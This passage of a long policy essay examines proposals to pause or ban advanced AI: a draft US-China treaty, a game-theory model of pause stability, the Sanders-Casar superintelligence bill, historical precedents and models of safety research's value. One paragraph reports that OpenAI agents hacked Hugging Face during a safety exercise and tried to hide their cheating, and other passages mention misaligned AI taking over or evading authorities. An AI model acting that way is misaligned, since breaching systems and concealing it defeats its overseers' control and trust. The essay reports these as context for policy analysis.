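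Nate Soares of MIRI has the opposite complaint. He calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to reach wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like modern methods. He hopes trying the plan would produce enough evidence to persuade governments to shut development down.

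### A treaty that stops sooner

Soares's colleagues have drafted an agreement for such a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. Most of the agreement's main terms differ from those in *AI 2040*.

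| | *AI 2040* | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Rise until 2035, to about the level of top human experts | Stop before AI can automate AI research |
| Training | In audited data centres, under a ceiling that both countries raise | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, with approval required above 10²² |
| Chips | In audited sites, with new data centres open to destruction | No more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites |
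| Research | Published | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| End | Restart in 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved | When superintelligence can be made safely, possibly after decades |

The training limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules on chips would reach many universities and small companies. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose strict limits because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

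A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chip supplies. If necessary, members would disrupt a dangerous project themselves. The agreement's proponents think such pressure is essential because an agreement between only the two leading countries would buy perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

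According to a November 2025 paper, the proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but advances in AI could weaken it. Models have since become much better at AI research, and the treaty would leave them running. It therefore depends even more on its ban on research, the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, which are large and expensive, but they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

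Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could exceed limits like the treaty's by training in secret unless governments also tighten hardware registration rules.

The authors acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, surrender America's lead, hurt investors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist. Kokotajlo thinks a complete shutdown would be less stable than his own plan, partly because his plan lets countries speed up if they suspect that a hidden project is gaining on them. He would consider switching to a shutdown if it proved easier to agree on and maintain.

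### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* uses game theory to estimate how long two countries would maintain a pause. In the main example, the countries plan a 36-month pause from the start of the takeoff, when one is six months ahead. Both continue safety research during the pause. Each government can comply or secretly advance, which arms-control specialists call a breakout.

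Gan assigns a value to each outcome. If both countries comply, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0, because a race is riskier and costs more. If one country breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they end up in a race that both wanted to avoid.

Monitoring can change this if it exposes a breakout early enough. The other country then resumes its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Suppose that monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average while someone is cheating, and that the victim has *w* months in which a response still works. The chance of a finding in time is

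1 − e^(−*mw*)

A government complies if 2.5 is at least as good as gambling on 3.2 with a risk of ending up with 1.0. This requires

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. The two conditions are compatible only if the victim has at least 6.9 months to respond.

At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement while its rival stayed paused. Because both countries keep adding chips, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of perfect compliance and 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's AI has improved. It drops below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause. From then on, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed the agreement's value to either side.

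| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

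In the game, matched safety research helps sustain the agreement by lowering the chance of catastrophe under it from 10% to 6.8%, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. With monitoring at half the price, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. That is the longest that can be measured in the game, because after that the 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

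In this game, the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating at the start gives inspectors only a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time, so 68% of attempts would succeed. Governments still comply because the gamble isn't quite worth it, assuming they calmly weigh the risks against the gains. A country that wanted to keep its rival's chance of success below 10% would need six times as much monitoring. That is 3.5 times what either side would pay for, so a more cautious government might never sign.

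A pause would be valuable if it held. In Gan's simulation, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. That falls to 27% if the countries pause together for one year, 7% for two years and about 2% for three. But if both takeoffs run to completion, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%.

### Could the pause in *AI 2040* last five years?

The pause in *AI 2040* lasts 60 months, well beyond every date in the table. Some of those dates depend on Gan's choice of a 36-month pause, so it is fairer to extend the game to 60 months. In a calculation from Gan's equations, an agreement with monitoring at half the cost would then last until about month 37, and adding matched safety research would extend it to about month 42. For the agreement to last all 60 months, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of Gan's baseline. By then a rival could catch up in little more than a month, so even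 a short dispute over the inspectors' findings could use up the time to respond.

The two countries would also probably be more evenly matched than those in Gan's example, because *AI 2040* deliberately lets others catch up before the pause begins. Between equals, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long the agreement holds then depends on how large a lead a country needs to gain a decisive advantage. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the lead has to equal 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months is enough.

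A cheater in Gan's game can use a full national programme, including all the chips that have accumulated. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, most of those chips sit where the rival can watch them and can destroy the newer ones. If this arrangement works, a cheater is left with its hidden chips and perhaps the older data centres, and growth in compute no longer shortens the time to respond. The five-year pause seems plausible only if the arrangement works, because monitoring alone would probably not sustain it for that long.

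Whether an agreement holds then depends on whether governments would really respond to cheating, and Gan's game supports Davidson's worry that they might not. A threat to resume a race works only if racing is better than waiting while the other side cheats. This is true in Gan's main example, but with the much higher risks from the simulation, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

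Limiting the number of chips would help more directly. In Gan's model, the time a pause can hold is limited because research capacity grows during it, so a deal that also stopped the growth of compute would remove that limit. Davidson's ban on new data centres would stop that growth, but he would allow methods to improve, which could also speed up a breakout. Freezing both would be more stable in the model, but would sacrifice the economic growth that *AI 2040* offers as a reason to sign.

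These dates are not forecasts, because no evidence supports the values that Gan assigns to survival or control, and small changes in the assumptions can shift the dates. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the main example ends at month 10.8. The game includes the cost of inspections but not the danger that they reveal military secrets. It has only two countries, and it leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which would make it harder. Governments in the game can't choose to build fewer chips, and a country that has begun to cheat can't stop. Even where an agreement is possible, racing remains stable too, because a country that expects its rival to race has no reason to hold back.

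### Precedents and talks

Rivals have kept agreements for longer than Gan's dates imply. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander cites both cases as precedents for how an AI deal could fail. Much of the damage to both agreements came from outside politics, which Gan's model doesn't include and better inspections wouldn't have prevented.

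Arms control also had an advantage over an AI pause, because stored warheads don't help a country build the next one faster, whereas a country can use all the chips it accumulates during a pause for AI research on the day the pause ends. Gan cites work arguing that arms control is still rare, because inspections that reassure a rival can also expose a country's weaknesses.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to work that Gan cites, such treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply. However, companies could replace those chemicals with others, while a country that gives up more capable AI has no similar substitute. An AI agreement would need fewer members at first, which would make it easier to negotiate.

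In interview excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, while advanced AI might turn on its developers. This gives each government a reason for restraint whatever its rival does. He prefers to compare the deal with American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials who didn't trust each other planned together constantly. But that alliance had a common enemy and fell apart soon after defeating it. An AI agreement would similarly depend on both governments continuing to see AI as a threat, even after a pause had lasted years without a disaster.

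The United States and China have no agreement to limit frontier AI, and neither government currently appears to want one. Trump and Xi planned a summit for late September 2026, but both governments dismissed Amodei's proposal for pacing. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since much of China's progress depends on America's. If verification equipment takes up to two years to develop, work on it would have to begin by 2027 to ensure it is ready for a deal in 2029.

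## Whether delay can become prevention

A delay becomes prevention if it never ends. Even the strictest proposals expect an end, though. *AI 2040* lifts its pause in 2040 if all goes well, and the draft treaty would permit superintelligence once people can make it safely. Many people go further and say that any delay has to end, whatever governments want. Their argument usually has four premises:

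1. AGI promises so much wealth and power that someone will always want to build it.
2. Once people know how to build it, nobody can make them forget.
3. Building it keeps getting cheaper, so more and more people will be able to.
4. A ban fails if even one of them goes ahead.

### Is AGI inevitable?

The first premise looks obvious when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but Grace argues that economic incentives are weaker than people think. For example, Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 that penicillin mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The example has little bearing on AI, because companies are already making a serious effort to develop it.

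Grace has a better argument, which is that a machine likely to destroy its builder is worthless to the builder. In a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) applies the same reasoning to governments. He argues that no state gains from an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty, so in principle all of them could agree to prohibit superintelligence.

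This argument works only if governments and companies believe they would lose control of the AI. A president who puts that risk at 5% may still think the race is worth winning, though a serious accident could change what people believe about alignment. The argument is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence, because AI that does ordinary office work as well as people do would be very profitable even if it never became more capable.

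The second premise is only partly true. Nobody knows how to build AGI yet, so there is no complete method to forget, although the missing knowledge may be small if the shortest forecasts are right. People also lose skills they stop using. In the 2000s, American weapons laboratories found that they could no longer make Fogbank, a material in some American nuclear warheads, and spent years relearning how. AI researchers would probably forget more slowly, because they can store code and finished models on a few drives, and anyone can use today's models to get explanations of most published methods.

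The cost of developing advanced AI keeps falling, partly because so many people are paid to reduce it. A ban would drive away much of the money and talent, so the cost would fall more slowly. It probably wouldn't stop falling, since companies would still improve chips for phones and games. How low it could go is unknown, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so nothing in physics requires a data centre for general intelligence.

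As for the fourth premise, governments certainly do cheat on bans. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme until the early 1990s. But a defector needs the means to succeed as well as the will. Suppose that three governments are able to build AGI in secret and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does so for 50 years is

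0.99^(3 × 50) ≈ 22%

If costs fall until 100 organisations can build AGI, the chance that none of them does so within a year is only 37%. If inspectors stop nine out of ten attempts, the chance of getting through 50 years without AGI rises to 86% with three governments, but is still below 1% with 100 organisations. Cheaper training therefore makes it much harder to prevent a single defector.

The argument for inevitability is that the yearly chance of someone building AGI never falls to zero, and perhaps grows. If that is right, a ban will eventually fail, but that could take, for example, five years or 500, and most people alive today would count a 500-year delay as prevention.

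### Proposals for a permanent ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, reject the first premise. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so no country can win the race. They want a worldwide ban under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they want governments to enforce it, with military force if necessary. They also hope people will find ways to make human researchers more intelligent, so even their ban might end one day.

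The most prominent attempt to write a ban into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

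The pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such models, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or make them inoperable.

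Whether the permanent ban would also prevent AGI depends on how it defines superintelligence, and that definition changed during September. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. AGI matches human performance by definition, so that version would have outlawed it. The definition they presented three weeks later, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires that an AI exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An AI that only matches human performance might therefore be legal.

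However, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Almost any AGI would have at least one of these abilities, and some existing models may too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a safety exercise tried to hide their cheating. A strict reading of the clause on precursors would do more to prevent AGI than the ban on superintelligence itself, though a loose reading would do little.

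The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), one of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a more modest hope than the word "permanent" suggests.

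The president of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical progress and lower costs (ITIF, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach.

Casar acknowledges another objection, that a compulsory pause at home makes no sense without an international agreement. Under the bill, the new department would have to seek one with the State Department's help. Without an agreement, an American ban would prevent only American superintelligence, and China could take the lead within about a year of a complete halt.

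The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Both versions are still in committee and expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original backers, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day of the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that the shape of AI legislation is still unclear. President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto from him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans change theirs, a federal ban could come too late if the shorter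 AGI forecasts are right.

A British bill has equally poor prospects. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom and to give the government monitoring and control powers. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government won't support it but is considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A British law wouldn't require any leading AI developer to stop worldwide, so the bill matters mainly as a first step towards international rules.

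### Technologies that people have held back

People who think prevention is possible often appeal to history. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that many at the time thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. In *No True Scotland*, he argues that evidence from premodern societies should count too, though he accepts that we can probably learn more from recent ones.

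A long list of abandoned technologies doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Not every abandoned technology is an example of restraint, either. Electric cars lost to petrol a century ago at least partly because their batteries were poor. The details of individual cases are more useful than the length of the list.

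**Human reproductive cloning.** In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding declaration. The United States has never passed a federal ban. Almost 30 years after Dolly, there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person.

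The restraint has held despite considerable technical progress. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, and a customer can have a pet dog cloned for about $50,000. Grace points out that countries hold back without explicit coordination, even though some human genetic technologies might make them more competitive. In the neighbouring field of gene editing, the norm held even after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies with edited genes in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and other scientists mostly condemned him.

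Many people find AGI disturbing, as they do cloning, and disgust or fear can restrain rivals who have signed no agreement. But cloning offers very little to a company or an army. Most attempts still fail, and a cloned child takes 20 years to grow up. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment also gave him no power to resist arrest or to repeat it a million times. Someone who built AGI could copy it within hours and might use the copies to evade the authorities.

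**Nuclear power.** US regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although utilities finished many that already had permits. Stricter safety rules, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Utilities also had less reason to build them, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Regulators approved four reactors in 2012. The owners of two, in South Carolina, abandoned the project in 2017. The other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

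This required no treaty or police state. It happened in the country that had led the industry, and reactor design advanced slowly elsewhere too. Yet other countries kept building reactors. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is building more reactors than anyone else. American restraint is now weakening because demand has returned, partly from AI. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart.

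Frontier AI is in some ways as easy to regulate as nuclear power, because it needs billions of dollars, a few specialised suppliers and buildings that are hard to hide. But the Americans who gave up reactors could burn coal and gas instead, and they lost no decisive advantage to France. A country that gave up AGI would have no obvious substitute and might worry a great deal about who else had it.

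**Supersonic airliners.** Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Two years later, the US aviation regulator banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because the sonic boom disturbed people below. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that only two airlines flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. In early 2025, the American company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June, Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban.

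The ban therefore lasted about 50 years, and it weakened once engineers had an answer to the problem that had justified it. This is roughly what supporters of a conditional AI pause want. But the ban was easy to keep while supersonic travel made little money. It also never applied to air forces, which flew supersonic fighters because speed could win battles. A ban on AGI that exempted military research would have the same gap, and the gap would be more dangerous.

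**Nuclear weapons.** In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, helped limit the spread, as did American promises to defend allies and controls on enriched uranium and plutonium. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers despite these efforts.

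Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, and nearly all of them kept working on it after Germany surrendered. The countries that already had the weapons led later efforts to restrict them. They had good reason to stop other countries from getting the weapons, but refused to give up their own.

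Of the four technologies, nuclear weapons most resemble AGI, because they were decisive and governments knew it. Fissile material is also roughly comparable to advanced chips, since both are scarce inputs that inspectors can count. The comparison is discouraging for prevention. Nuclear restraint has been a partial success, in that the world has lived with nine nuclear powers for two decades. A similar result would be a complete failure for AGI if people are right that a single misaligned superintelligence could take over, because a ban would have to hold everywhere.

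None of these cases involved rival countries giving up a decisive technology before anyone had it. The nearest precedent may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences that might have let one of them start a nuclear war and survive. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew to build missile defences against smaller powers. But the defences available in 1972 didn't work well, so neither side gave up much. History gives fairly good reasons to think that AGI could be delayed for decades if most people came to see it as dangerous and not very useful, but much weaker reasons if governments expect it to decide who dominates the world.

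### Does a lasting ban need a police state?

Some critics of a ban accept that it could work but think enforcing it would be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster (not the Peter Barnett of MIRI who studied compute caps), argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state to hold in the long run. Nora Belrose, who researches the inner workings of AI models, worried that a global government strong enough to enforce such a ban could become a permanent tyranny, which she regards as an existential catastrophe in itself.

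Their reasoning follows from the third and fourth premises. The ban has to cover every country if researchers can move to one with looser rules, and every computer if training eventually becomes possible on a personal computer.

Ordinary regulators have stifled whole fields without monitoring everyone who might work in them. Nuclear regulators, for example, made reactors so slow and expensive to build that investors left and engineers trained for something else. Most innovation in an industry comes from a few places where money, suppliers and skilled people gather, and such places are hard to rebuild elsewhere once they break up. Frontier AI depends on a handful of companies and the few others that supply their chips. A licensing agency could do a lot of damage to that industry by refusing licences and using inspectors and fines to enforce its decisions.

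This reply is convincing as long as AGI needs a large industry. Investors leave an industry that can't sell its product, and a company with 100,000 chips has offices to inspect and executives to prosecute. The reply is much less convincing if a small group can train AGI on a rack of chips, because the group may not care about profit. A government agency with a secret budget wouldn't care about profit either.

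The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Barnett accepted that existing institutions might achieve a pause of about 50 years by gradually tightening their rules, but thought a 1,000-year pause would require something more drastic. The historical cases also cover only decades. The two sides disagree partly about whether 50 years would be enough, and partly about how soon cheap training would force governments to become more intrusive.

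Controls on the few factories that make advanced chips could postpone that choice, since old chips eventually wear out. The controls would also have to cover better chips made for other purposes, such as games consoles, or advances in those chips would gradually weaken them. Even then, AI methods would keep improving, so the controls would only buy time.

It is also doubtful whether a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation. The Soviet Union controlled its citizens more tightly than most governments have, and it collapsed after 69 years. An institution can last for centuries only if each new generation is persuaded to maintain it, and people who hate it are harder to persuade. Belrose's worry applies best to a tyranny that polices its citizens with AI, since it might no longer need their support.

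### Delay with no end date

Governments can agree on a two-year pause and then decide whether to extend it. If they extend it every time, the pause lasts indefinitely, even though nobody agreed to a permanent ban. A renewable pause is politically easier at the start because each government can later decline to extend it.

If each term lasts *L* years and governments renew it with probability *p* every time, the pause lasts

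*L* / (1 − *p*)

years on average. For two-year terms, a 50-year pause takes 24 renewals in a row.

| Chance of each renewal | Average length of pause | Chance that it lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 years | 0.5% |
| 90% | 20 years | 8% |
| 97% | 67 years | 48% |
| 99% | 200 years | 79% |

A pause that looks very secure at each renewal is therefore still likely to end within a lifetime. If the chance of renewal stays fixed at anything below 100%, the pause is certain to end eventually. But it could last forever if renewal gets easier with practice. For example, if the first renewal has a 10% chance of failing and that chance halves each time, the pause has about an 81% chance of never ending. Whether delay can become prevention depends on whether renewals get easier or harder.

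Some temporary bans have lasted, while others have lapsed. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and planned to review it by 1990. The moratorium is still in force more than 40 years later, though Norway and Iceland have continued hunting and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. From the early 1980s, the US Congress renewed a ban on new oil leases off much of the coast each year, but it let the ban lapse in 2008 after petrol rose above $4 a gallon.

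The whaling moratorium continues unless three-quarters of the voting members agree to end it, whereas the drilling ban expired when Congress failed to renew it. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is more like the whaling moratorium, because it lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has written its rules. A president who neglected to staff the department would prolong the pause by accident. A later Congress could still end the pause by repealing the law.

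The incentives mattered at least as much as the rules. By 1982, people had cheap substitutes for most whale products and many had come to like whales, whereas nobody had a substitute for petrol in 2008. An AI pause would become easier to renew if people found they could live well with existing models, researchers moved to other fields, and a generation grew up seeing superintelligence as unacceptable, as most people now see cloning babies.

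A long pause would probably become harder to sustain as training got cheaper. Unless governments also stopped the growth of compute, each renewal would leave less time to respond to cheating than the one before. Unlike the makers of supersonic airliners, the AI companies might also remain rich by selling their existing models, and they could spend the money on lobbying. Common Dreams reports that, according to Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, the one federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. If a company whose chief executive argues for pacing AI development lobbies like this, other companies would presumably fight a long pause harder.

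Every renewal also gives officials a chance to wrongly decide that AGI has become safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Officials would face that problem every two years, under pressure from people who believe that waiting delays treatments for disease and slows growth. They would also have to resist a government that was losing a war or believed its rival was cheating. Even after 20 calm reviews, the pause could end at the next one for reasons that had little to do with AI.

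## What extra time does for safety research

A delay makes AI safer only if people use it to learn how to do so. If researchers learn little during a two-year pause, officials will have no better reason to end it than they had at the start. Safety research includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous behaviour. A contributor quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* would use slower development to greatly improve interpretability, automate alignment research and give independent auditors plenty of practice overseeing AI companies.

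Nobody knows how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan represents this as a single number, the productivity of safety research, and calculates how much a delay is worth at different levels of productivity.

### How much research a safety promise requires

Suppose a government promises to keep the hazard below a ceiling during the takeoff. It also promises to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, because a rival might need only about a year to catch up. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so it may last at most 30 months.

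In the model, hazard comes both from running the current AI and from advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

hazard = (danger of running + danger of advancing) × e^(−*S*)

Each time *S* grows by ln 2, or about 0.69, the hazard of every later AI halves. Without any safety research, the final AI in Gan's scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from running, so a catastrophe would occur after 11 days on average. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability.) The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. To reach it, the hazard must fall 57-fold, which takes 5.84 halvings. The 17-month minimum given earlier comes from this gap.

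How long a halving takes depends on the share of compute that goes to safety research, *s*. Each month *S* grows by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 5%))

At a share of 5%, which the scenario treats as normal, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a halving takes about eight months. Returns diminish steeply. A company that put all its compute into safety would use 20 times as much as usual but learn only 2.7 times as fast, so each halving would still take 2.94 months. The company therefore needs at least

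5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months

of the 30 available. If safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes, it takes proportionally longer. At 57% of the assumed productivity, the research fills all 30 months. Below that, no rule of any kind can keep both promises.

The minimum rises if the rival is closer. The estimates of China's chip supply discussed earlier imply that China might catch up in nine months, or even seven. The takeoff could then last only 27 or 25 months, respectively, and safety research would need to be at least 64% or 69% as productive as assumed.

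Even these minimums are too optimistic, because they assume a company uses every chip for safety throughout the period, which would leave none for building the final AI.

### A year of safety research first

Gan therefore looks for a policy that a company could actually follow. The company puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. It then develops AI along the path it would otherwise have taken, exactly a year late. By then, as explained earlier, this needs an eighth of its chips, which leaves seven-eighths for safety.

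Both promises hold under this policy if safety research has at least 69% of the assumed productivity. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for a full-speed takeoff in the main scenario. But customers receive nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% over five years. The five-year loss is small only because services grow so fast that most of the value comes in the later years.

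The table compares this policy with cheaper ones. The scenario assumes a productivity of 1. The 3.1 in the first row is calculated from Gan's equations.

| What the company does | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 3.1 | 75% at a productivity of 1 | None | None |
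| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69, 2% at 1 | 100% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research, then 5% of compute on safety | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 51% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | 1.00 | 8% at 1 | 52% | 4.1% |

The last policy looks the most practical because it leaves 39% of compute for customers after the first 7.5 months. Few companies could go 30 months without revenue unless a government covered their expenses. But a government could rely on the cheaper policy only if it knew that safety research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes. Good evidence of this would cut the five-year cost of the same two promises by more than two-thirds.

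### Where the numbers come from

Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and that the scenario's figures are judgments. The 75% risk, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff are all estimates by the AI Futures Project.

Gan derived the productivity figure from the same group's guess that good regulation would lower the risk to about 40%, by calculating how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause to have that effect. The result was that each month of research would have to cut later hazard by 8.3%. So the model can't show that a year of research would make AI much safer, because that is one of its inputs. Someone who thinks the same year would lower the risk only to 55% is, by the same calculation, assuming that safety research is a little over half as productive.

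Many people also start from a much lower estimate of the risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Lower estimates don't change the productivity that the promises require, as long as the government lowers the ceiling in proportion. If it kept the original ceiling, its task would be easier.

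The scenario also assumes that what researchers learn from the first AI of the takeoff applies equally well to the last. If half of that knowledge stops applying as AI improves, a year of research, followed by normal development with all spare compute devoted to safety, is no longer enough, even at a productivity of 1.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. Gan tested versions of the domestic rules that each use up the full year. Under this assumption, minimum shares of compute raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that only older models may do research raises it by 16.8. Both rules prolong the time that the world lives with dangerous AI while nobody is learning to control it. An early 12-month pause still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because companies later use their accumulated chips to get through the dangerous stages faster.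 That last result is fragile because it assumes that a rapid advance through those stages is no more dangerous than a slow one, which people who worry about a compute overhang reject.

### When a delay is worth most

Each month of a pause adds knowledge that makes all later AI safer, but it also exposes the world to the current AI for another month. In Gan's model, the month is worth taking if

*m* × *A* > *w*

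where *m* is the knowledge gained, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, with the usual 5% of compute on safety, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002. One month of pause therefore removes about 0.117 of total hazard. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff goes on and turns negative at about month 16. By then the current AI is already dangerous to keep running, and not much danger lies ahead for new knowledge to prevent.

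This calculation favours pausing early, but it assumes researchers learn as much from weaker AI as from stronger AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes they learn much more once they have the stronger AI to study.

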